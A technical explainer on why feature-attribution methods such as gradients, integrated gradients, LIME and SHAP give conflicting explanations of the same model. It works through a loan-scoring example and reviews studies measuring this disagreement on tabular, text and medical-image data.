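# Why explanations of the same AI model disagree

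## Models, explanations and what counts as disagreement

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a machine-learning model, and usually one input to it, and returns an account of what produced the output. Two methods can return different accounts of the same output. Suppose a bank scores loan applications on two things: $u$, the share of the credit-card limit an applicant has used, and $m$, the number of payments the applicant has missed. The score is

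$$f(u,m) = 2u + 3\,(1 - e^{-m})$$

and the bank declines anyone above 4. An applicant who has used 80% of the limit and missed three payments scores 4.45, so the bank turns the loan down. US rules entitle the applicant to an explanation, as Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, point out. One common method, gradient times input, credits 1.60 points to card use and 0.45 to missed payments, which makes card use the top reason. Another, occlusion, credits 1.60 to card use and 2.85 to missed payments, which reverses the order.

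Both results are calculated correctly. The score climbs steeply with the first missed payment and has almost levelled off by the third. Gradient times input depends on the slope at three missed payments, which is close to zero. Occlusion measures how far the score would fall if all three missed payments were removed, and it would fall a long way.

Explanations of models trained on real data also disagree. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ran four explanation methods on one person's income prediction. The model, a gradient-boosted tree with 12 inputs, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. One method gave the first input a large share of the credit, while another ranked the ninth highest.

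### The methods and what they compute

Here, a model is a trained function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a number $f(x)$, such as a risk score. Each $x_i$ is a feature. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number $\phi_i$ for its influence on one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) collects the formulas for dozens of attribution methods in one notation. Most of the research on disagreement covers a handful of these methods.

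The **gradient** is the slope of the output with respect to one feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The size of a slope depends on the feature's units. For the loan applicant, the slopes are 2 per full credit limit used and 0.15 per missed payment, and it is not obvious how to compare them. **Gradient times input** removes the units by multiplying each slope by the feature's value, $\phi_i = x_i \,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$.

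**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Some versions average the absolute value of the slope instead. Researchers use SmoothGrad mostly on images, where the raw gradient can jump from one pixel to the next and produce a speckled map. The signed average above is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, so SmoothGrad describes a slightly different function from the original model.

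**Integrated gradients** needs a reference, a value that stands in for a feature treated as missing. (Much of the literature says "baseline".) The method walks in a straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the slopes on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. With a clean record $(0,0)$ as the reference, the applicant's attributions are 1.60 and 2.85, which add up to the full score.

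**Occlusion** replaces one feature with its reference value, leaves the others alone and records the change in output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x'_i \text{ in place of } x_i).$$

In the loan model, occlusion gives the same numbers as integrated gradients because the two features act separately. The numbers differ when the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Sarpong and Commey use the example $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With a reference of zero, removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature 1, and these add up to 2 although the output is only 1. Integrated gradients gives each feature one half.

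**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, treats the model as a black box. It makes altered copies $z$ of the input, runs the model on each, weights each copy by its closeness to the original and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the results:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated fits. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the attribution. The altered copies and their weights make up the neighbourhood, the region in which the explanation is meant to match the model. Nair and colleagues, who work at the bank Wells Fargo, want to account for the gap between a declined credit applicant and an approved one. They point out that if the two records lie far apart, a straight line fitted near the declined applicant may be badly wrong at the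 approved one. In the loan model, a line with the local slope of 0.15 predicts that clearing three missed payments would lower the score by 0.45, but the true drop is 2.85.

The **Shapley value** comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. In this setting the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and the reference fills in the rest. Add the features one at a time, note how much each changes the output on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival:

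$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before feature $i$ in a random order. For $x_1x_2$ the first feature to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets one half on average. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once:

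- the shares add up to the total;
- interchangeable players get equal shares;
- a player who never changes anything gets zero;
- the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each.

The proof establishes uniqueness only for a given $v$, and an analyst can define "present" and "missing" in several ways, each of which can give a different $v$.

Two methods can disagree even when they use the same reference. The Shapley value and integrated gradients give the same attributions for $x_1x_2$ but different ones for $x_1x_2^2$. At $(1,1)$ with a zero reference, integrated gradients attributes one third of the latter function's output to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, while the Shapley value attributes half to each.

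Computing the Shapley value exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, more than a million for 20 features. **KernelSHAP**, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 as part of a family of methods named SHAP, turns the job into a regression. A mask $z$ marks each feature as kept ($z_i = 1$) or replaced ($z_i = 0$). KernelSHAP fits $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the model's outputs on masked inputs by least squares, with the weight

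$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

on a mask that keeps $|z|$ features. The weight is infinite for the masks that keep everything or nothing, so the fit has to match the model exactly at those two points. A fit to all the masks returns the exact Shapley values. In practice analysts use a random sample of masks, and the answer is an estimate. The regression has the same form as LIME's, with other weights and no penalty.

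For the declined applicant, the methods with a fixed formula come out as follows.

| Method | Card use | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.00 per full limit | 0.15 per payment |
| SmoothGrad ($\sigma = 1$) | 2.00 per full limit | 0.25 per payment |
| Gradient times input | 1.60 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| Occlusion, reference (0, 0) | 1.60 | 2.85 |
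| Shapley value, reference (0, 0) | 1.60 | 2.85 |

### Three causes of a difference

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how far explanation methods diverge on the same trained model, and this divergence is now usually called "the disagreement problem". It can arise because the methods target different quantities, because one of them approximates its target badly, or because random sampling shifted the result.

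A method's target quantity is the exact value it would return with unlimited samples and computation. Occlusion and gradient times input disagree in the opening example only because they have different targets. Two uses of the same method can also have different targets. Sarpong and Commey keep the model $x_1x_2$ and the input $(1,1)$ fixed and change only the reference, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. Integrated gradients gives each feature $1/2$ with the first reference. With the second, it gives the first feature $0$ and the second feature $1$, because only the second feature differs from the reference.

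Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, report a case of this kind from simulated credit files. One declined applicant has a recent serious delinquency and has used 53% of the available revolving credit. The attribution divides the gap between this applicant's score and the scores of applicants who passed. With the same model and applicant record, the largest contributor to the gap changes with the comparison group. Delinquency contributes most when the group is a broad sample of people who only just passed. Revolving credit use contributes most when the group is passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who use 27% of their revolving credit on average.

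When two explanations differ because they estimate different quantities, more computation will not remove the difference, only make it more certain. Somebody has to decide which comparison suits the purpose of the explanation.

Approximation error can also be systematic. Computers evaluate integrated gradients as a sum over a limited number of steps. If the program takes the slope at the end of each step, the applicant's missed payments get an attribution of 0.45 with one step, 1.91 with four and 2.77 with fifty, against a true value of 2.85. Card use ranks first with one step but not with four. Rerunning the one-step program gives 0.45 again, so repetition can't expose the error and averaging can't remove it. Taking more steps reduces the error. Checking completeness exposes it, because the one-step attributions add up to 2.05 instead of 4.45.

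The one-step figure equals gradient times input, which, as Sarpong and Commey note, is the one-step approximation of integrated gradients from a zero reference. The two lists for the loan can therefore disagree for two reasons. If the analyst wanted the local slope, the lists report different quantities and both are right. If the analyst wanted integrated gradients but used too few steps, one list is a bad estimate. The numbers are the same in both cases, so we can tell which case applies only from the analyst's stated objective.

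Sampling noise is variation between runs that comes from random draws inside the method. Shapley values are often estimated by averaging over a random sample of arrival orders instead of all of them. For $x_1x_2$, a single random order gives all the credit to whichever feature arrives last. With $M$ orders, each feature's estimate has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{M}$, or 0.05 for a hundred orders. The true values are equal, but any odd number of orders will rank one feature above the other, and the next run may well reverse the ranking. The remedy is to draw more samples or average several runs, and to report the spread. Some estimators, such as KernelSHAP on a limited sample of masks, have bias as well as variance, and averaging many small runs reduces only the variance.

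Researchers differ on whether explanations disagree when the methods behind them compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey would call it disagreement only after the analyst has matched the output, the features and the reference, and has measured the approximation error. When the quantities differ, they argue, "it would be strange if they agreed". Bordt and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their four methods measure different things, and reply that this is exactly their point. They are concerned about the loan applicant, who receives one list presented as the reasons and has no say in which method the bank picked. Each position seems right for a different person. An engineer who chooses the method can treat the difference as harmless, but it changes the reasons the applicant is given.

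### Where the contradiction appears

Disagreements can also be sorted by where a user runs into them, as *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) does. The paper assumes that the model is accurate and the explanations are faithful, meaning that they correctly reflect what the model does, and distinguishes three types of contradiction.

*Competing* explanations contradict each other within a single answer. An attribution may treat two closely related features as unrelated, which clashes with what the user knows about them. Conflicts also arise when a method returns a set of counterfactuals. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have reversed the decision, such as "the bank would have approved the loan had income been 10,000 euros higher". For a typical black-box model on a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different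 counterfactuals for each individual, and the advice in such a set can conflict. Bove and colleagues suggest using methods that account for correlations and interactions between features, or adding expert commentary to the numbers.

Explanations are *unstable* when one method gives different explanations where the user expects them to match, either between two runs on the same input or between two very similar inputs. One cause is random sampling inside the method, which researchers have replaced with a deterministic procedure. The model itself can also be the cause. Many neural networks are linear within regions of the input space, and crossing from one region to the next can change the gradient abruptly while barely changing the output. A faithful explanation has to change abruptly too, and smoothing out the change would hide something true about the model. Some researchers therefore leave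 the instability in place and report it to the user as a measure of uncertainty.

*Incompatible* explanations come from different methods applied to the same prediction. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives an example from an Australian credit dataset, in which several counterfactual algorithms give one rejected applicant different changes to make. Bove and colleagues attribute this type of disagreement to the lack of an agreed formal definition of a "good" explanation, so each method builds in its own assumptions. They also include disagreements between runs of a single method with different settings, as in the delinquency case. Some proposed remedies show the user both explanations, others merge them into one, and another trains a new model on which the methods disagree less. Bove and colleagues consider this last approach backwards, since people normally use explanations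 to learn about a model and do not rebuild the model to suit the explanations.

The types of contradiction do not match the causes neatly. Instability may come from sampling noise or from a model whose behavior really does change sharply between similar inputs, and the two call for opposite responses. Systematic approximation error is not one of the types, because they assume that explanations are faithful. Bove and colleagues class a method that misses its own mathematical objective as *misleading*, and they recommend checking for that first. This makes sense because comparing two methods is not very informative until the analyst knows that each has computed what it was supposed to compute.

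### When the model changes too

Two separately trained models can be equally accurate, and even make the same prediction for the same person, yet have different explanations. This is a different problem from disagreement about a single model, because there are two functions to explain and both explanations may be correct. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP attributions differed on a case where the predictions matched.

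Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study collinear features, which carry much of the same information. Their example is a credit model that uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income. When the model is trained 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income as the most important feature in about half of the models and the debt ratio in the rest. In boosted trees, this happens because whichever feature the first tree splits on accounts for the information the two share, so later trees gain little from the other. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and also put every pair of collinear features in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. These rankings describe importance across a whole dataset, not the reasons for one applicant's refusal.

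The type of model also affects the explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and kept the cases on which all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, the rank correlation between their SHAP attributions was below 0.5 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Part of the reason is that a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, whatever the other features are, whereas a tree can make one feature's effect depend on another.

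That gap was measured with a different explanation method for each kind of model. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for trees, on the tree-based models and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples on the logistic regression. When LIME explained both kinds of model on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear fits, which flatten differences between models, but some of the original gap may have come from the switch of algorithm.

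Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, with new seeds on identical data, and the attributions had a correlation of exactly 1.000. The retrained models were probably identical, because XGBoost samples neither rows nor columns at its default settings, so a new seed normally rebuilds the same trees. The result probably doesn't contradict Caraker and colleagues, since the flips they describe require some randomness in training.

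One proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models, which brings the flips below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. The average is a more stable measure of what models trained on such data tend to use. It is less useful to someone whose loan was refused, because at most one of the averaged models made the decision.

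## How often explanations of one prediction disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* gives the most detailed measurements of disagreement between explanation methods, combining interviews, experiments on trained models and a user study. Krishna and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, and some of its counts of models and participants differ from those in earlier versions.

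### What users count as a disagreement

The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance. All of them explained models as part of their daily work, and 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one (84%) had often run into disagreements between explanations. Because this is a share of data scientists, we can't tell from it what share of predictions gets conflicting explanations. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable-AI groups, whose members are more likely than most to notice the problem.

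All but one of the 25 data scientists thought that the raw numbers from different methods, such as LIME coefficients and Shapley values, were not comparable, so they compared the lists of features instead. Twenty-one saw a disagreement when the top features differed, and they usually looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen cared whether a feature pushed the output up or down, 18 cared about the order of the top features, and 16 cared about the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

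### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. They ranked the features in each explanation by the absolute value of their scores. Let $C$ be the set of features in the top $k$ of both explanations $A$ and $B$, and let $r_A(i)$ and $s_A(i)$ be the rank of feature $i$ in $A$ and the sign of its score.

- **Feature agreement** is the share of top features that the lists have in common: $|C|/k$.
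- **Rank agreement** counts only shared features in the same position: $|\{i \in C : r_A(i) = r_B(i)\}|/k$.
- **Sign agreement** counts only shared features with the same sign: $|\{i \in C : s_A(i) = s_B(i)\}|/k$.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires both: $|\{i \in C : r_A(i) = r_B(i),\ s_A(i) = s_B(i)\}|/k$.
- **Rank correlation** is Spearman's coefficient over $n$ features that the user selects. Without ties it equals $1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_A(i)-r_B(i))^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
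- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order: $\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\big[A \text{ and } B \text{ order } i, j \text{ alike}\big]$.

Suppose two methods explain why a bank declined a loan, and positive scores count towards the refusal.

| Feature | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Card use | +0.50 | +0.35 |
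| Missed payments | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Income | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Account age | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Loan size | +0.05 | +0.10 |

With $k=3$, both lists have the same top three features, so feature agreement is 1. Only income has the same position in both, which makes rank agreement 1/3. Card use and missed payments keep their signs but income does not, so sign agreement is 2/3. No feature keeps both its position and its sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. Across all five features, eight of the ten pairs are in the same order in both lists, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.8. The rank correlation is also 0.8.

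The same two lists therefore agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. Rank agreement is especially strict because a feature that slips one place scores the same as one that drops out of the list. Krishna and colleagues also tried a less strict version, in which each shared feature scores $1 - |r_A(i)-r_B(i)|/k$. It gives 0.78 for the loan example instead of 0.33.

### Results for tables, text and images

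The experiments used four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,937 criminal defendants, 7 features | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, gradient-boosted trees |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants, 20 features | The same four types |
| AG News | 127,600 sentences on four news topics | LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order |
| ImageNet | About 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 categories | ResNet-18, an image network |

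The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial score that US judges use to gauge whether a defendant will reoffend. The models predict whether that score is high or low. For images, the researchers explained ResNet-18's predictions on 1,449 photographs from another collection, PASCAL VOC, which includes outlines of the objects.

They compared all 15 pairs of six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The tree models have no usable gradients, which left only LIME and KernelSHAP to compare on those models.

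Sampling noise explains little of what they found. For each method that needs a sample size, they either raised it until the explanations stopped changing much or went well beyond the usual recommendation. On tabular data they used 2,000 samples. COMPAS has only 128 possible combinations of kept and replaced features, so KernelSHAP's samples would have covered nearly all of them. SmoothGrad averaged 500 noisy copies of each sentence and 200 of each image, where its inventors recommend 50. Three of the six methods involve no random draws: the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Noise therefore can't explain why the plain gradient consistently disagreed with the other two on tabular data. Some noise may remain in the KernelSHAP results for text, since 500 masks for a sentence of about 44 words is only about 11 masks per word.

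On COMPAS, a tabular dataset, agreement was highest between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and between gradient times input and integrated gradients. Pairs with one method from each group agreed much less. We would expect this from the formulas, since the first two methods report slopes and the other two report contributions. Still, for the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on more than one defendant, meaning that one method's ranking of the features was closer to the reverse of the other's than to a match.

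Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, partly because of how they are calculated. Any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement on COMPAS cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. Random rankings would average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement and only 0.14 on rank agreement. Krishna and colleagues treat any value below 0.75 on these measures as a non-trivial disagreement, but on COMPAS a value of 0.75 would be barely better than chance for feature agreement and very high for rank agreement.

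Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, perhaps because its 20 features can be ranked in many more orders than seven can. But disagreement did not rise drastically when the researchers added datasets with 54 and 128 features. The exception was that LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the 128-feature dataset.

Methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model is harder to approximate, so different methods are more likely to produce "differently false explanations". But the methods may also disagree without any of them being false. In a logistic regression, each feature's slope is a fixed weight times a factor common to all features. The gradient and SmoothGrad therefore rank features identically, and so do gradient times input and integrated gradients with a reference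 of zero. In a neural network, the relative sizes of the slopes can change from one input to another, so methods that sample different inputs can correctly rank features differently.

On news sentences, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that fewer than one top word in ten held the same position. Random orders would score about 0.02. Gradient-based methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP. For instance, the gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

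**Images.** Here the results split. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each photograph, and they agreed closely:

| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP on image regions |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, which is no relation at all.

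Krishna and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that agreement depends on how finely a method divides the image. This is plausible because the PASCAL VOC outlines usually mark only a few objects and the background, which leaves few regions to rank, whereas an image has tens of thousands of pixels, most of which barely affect the output. But the two comparisons also involve different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch regions off and fit a linear model to the results, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed even on tabular data, which has no pixels. To separate the two causes, someone would have to add up the pixel scores within each region and compare all the methods on the same regions.

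### How people choose between conflicting explanations

The researchers recruited 13 people from universities and 12 from industry for the user study. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS neural network and rated how much each pair agreed. They chose "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree" in 68% of cases. The researchers had picked pairs that conflicted strongly, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is.

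Participants then said which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered that it depended. When they did choose one, they picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that included it. Participants in industry chose KernelSHAP more often (80%) than those in academia (60%).

Participants gave three main kinds of reasons. In 33% of cases they judged the method by its theory, its stability or how recently its paper had come out. In 32% one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition can also hide a fault. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. If the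 model does depend on race, a user who prefers the more sensible-looking explanation will miss this dependence.

Finally, the researchers asked about everyday work. Of the 19 people who answered, 14 had encountered disagreements there. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, which one of them described as data scientists "picking their favorite algorithm". Five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. The study's widely quoted 86% is the first two groups combined, or 12 of the 14 people, although the paper's introduction attributes it to the participants in general. The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage for the profession, but it shows that experienced users can lack a settled method.

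### Other measurements

An earlier study, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), found low agreement on text. It compared LIME, integrated gradients, two approximations of Shapley values, and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network. The study used 500 examples from each of five datasets and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. The invented loan lists would score 0.6. The average was 0.43 for an LSTM-type network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. A tau of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

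Agreement between two methods can depend as much on the model as on the methods themselves. On one set of film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 for the LSTM-type network and 0.05 for DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should not judge a method by its agreement with others, since many different rankings may be equally faithful to a complex model. Strong agreement does not show that two methods are faithful either, because they can share the same flaw.

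Recent work on other data has mostly found the same pattern, in which methods with similar formulas agree. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (Rahman, Shuva and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of networks that predict adolescents' cognitive scores from brain scans. Correlations were at least 0.96 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, but as low as −0.35 between integrated gradients and the plain gradient. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies five methods to a language model that sorts medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME had the highest average overlap, but it was only 0.31, measured as the number of words both methods picked divided by the number either picked. In one correctly classified abstract, no word appeared in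 all five methods' lists.

Applied studies on tabular data compare SHAP and LIME more often than any other pair, and the results vary widely. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods share between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports no rank correlation above 0.11 between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Agreement is much higher in *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which studies models that infer where a person is looking from electrodes near the eyes. The correlation between SHAP and LIME there is 0.72 to 0.83 for three ensembles of trees but only 0.24 for a single decision tree, the simplest of the four models, so complexity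 alone does not predict disagreement.

Some of these comparisons set explanations of individual predictions against descriptions of a model's general behaviour. Permutation importance describes general behaviour, because it measures how much accuracy falls when a feature is shuffled across the whole test set. The gaze study compared LIME's explanations of selected examples with SHAP rankings for the whole dataset, and these could differ even if SHAP and LIME agreed on every prediction.

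The choice of measure also changes the result on real data. On a credit-risk model, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME share eight of their top ten features overall, but the feature LIME ranks first is only eleventh in SHAP's ranking. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* compares three methods on 200 small pictures of clothing. Integrated gradients agrees best with LIME when measured by rank correlation over all pixels (0.63, against 0.37 with SHAP), but best with SHAP when measured by overlap among the top tenth of pixels (0.34, against 0.28 with LIME). Overlap is probably more useful for finding which parts of a picture matter most, since the rank correlation depends mainly on the order of pixels that hardly matter.

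### Medical images

Medical studies often compare heat maps by intersection over union, the area that both maps highlight divided by the total area that they highlight between them. In *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks*, Kakulavarapu, Delbarre and colleagues (2026) used LIME and Grad-CAM to explain two networks' classifications of 245 embryo images. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heat map from gradients in a late layer of an image network. The overlap between the two methods' maps averaged only about 25–27%. It was lowest for blastocysts, the most developed embryos, even though both networks classified all of them correctly. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers drew the highlighted areas. They selected Grad-CAM's areas by colour and filled in the regions that LIME had outlined, so the areas could differ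 in size. If one area is twice the size of the other, the score cannot exceed 50%.

*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (Bitew, Almaw and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on predictions about malaria parasites in blood smears. Each method's map highlighted exactly a quarter of the image. The maps had an average overlap of 0.58, against about 0.14 for areas placed at random. The paper also reports that predictions were more accurate when the areas highlighted by at least two methods matched the parasite's position as marked by a person, 86.2% against 78.9%. This doesn't show that agreement between methods is a sign of a correct diagnosis, because each method was compared with the person's marking rather than with the other methods. The test also can't be used on a new image until someone has marked the parasite.

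In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) found consistently low overlap between the chest X-ray pixels that LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM marked as most important. A radiologist who reviewed 60 of the cases gave most of the explanations the lowest score for clinical relevance.

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared each explanation method's maps with pathologists' markings and scored the method's faithfulness to the model. A variant of Grad-CAM matched the markings best, and SHAP scored highest on faithfulness, so the best method depended on the measure. The study did not compare the methods' maps with each other, and two methods can earn different scores while highlighting much of the same tissue. Yesil Science's August 2026 news report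 on the study, *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs*, said that explanation tools "cannot agree on what matters most", but the study did not measure this.

Disagreement between methods can also change what researchers conclude about the models. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) measured how much the heat maps of three chest X-ray networks changed during the last phase of training. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly before and after that phase. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations (its before and after heat maps overlapped by 0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201). With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable, by 0.69 to 0.64. A developer who reported only one method could present either network as the more stable.

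Attribution methods can also disagree when developers use them to train a model to give better explanations. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) scores a language model's written explanations by how well they match its attributions. Across 10,880 examples, the same explanation scored highest under both LIME and a version of integrated gradients only about 20% of the time. Training the model to score well under one method did little to improve its scores under the other.

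## How the loss function and the neighbourhood change an explanation

Explanation methods tend to agree when their formulas are similar and often conflict when they aren't. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, account for this by showing that eight common methods all fit a simple function to the model around the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use for the fit (the neighbourhood) and in how they score mismatches between the function and the model (the loss function).

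### Eight methods as one calculation

Han and colleagues call their framework local function approximation. An analyst starts with a model $f$ and an input $x_0$ and chooses:

- a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple functions, which for all eight methods is the linear functions;
- a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, which is a probability distribution over random changes $\xi$;
- a way of applying a change to the input, usually by addition or multiplication, to get an altered input $x_\xi$;
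- a loss $\ell$, which measures the mismatch between the simple function and the model.

The explanation is the simple function with the lowest expected loss:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

The weights of this linear function are the feature attribution. Han and colleagues also require the expected loss to be zero only if $g$ equals $f$ throughout the neighbourhood.

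They use two losses. Squared error is the squared gap between the outputs of the two functions. Gradient matching is the squared gap between their slopes, $\lVert \nabla_\xi f - \nabla_\xi g \rVert^2$, and it ignores any constant difference between the outputs. A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so the weights $w$ that minimise this loss are the average of the model's slopes over the neighbourhood:

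$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\xi f - w\big] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\xi f\big].$$

If the changes are Gaussian noise added to the input, this average is SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. If we instead multiply the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1, the altered inputs lie on the straight line from zero to the input. By the chain rule, each slope then gains a factor of $x_i$, and the average is integrated gradients with a reference of zero.

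The table places all eight methods. Its last column gives their exact results for the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ added | Squared error | $(1+s^2,\ 2)$ |
| SmoothGrad | The same | Gradient matching | $(1+s^2,\ 2)$ |
| Gradient | The same, as $s$ shrinks to 0 | Gradient matching | $(1,\ 2)$ |
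| Integrated gradients | Input multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | $(1/3,\ 2/3)$ |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradient matching | $(1,\ 2)$ |
| LIME | Features set to zero at random, with more weight on inputs close to the original | Squared error | $(0.4,\ 0.4)$ for one set of weights |
| KernelSHAP | Features set to zero at random, with the Shapley weights | Squared error | $(1/2,\ 1/2)$ |
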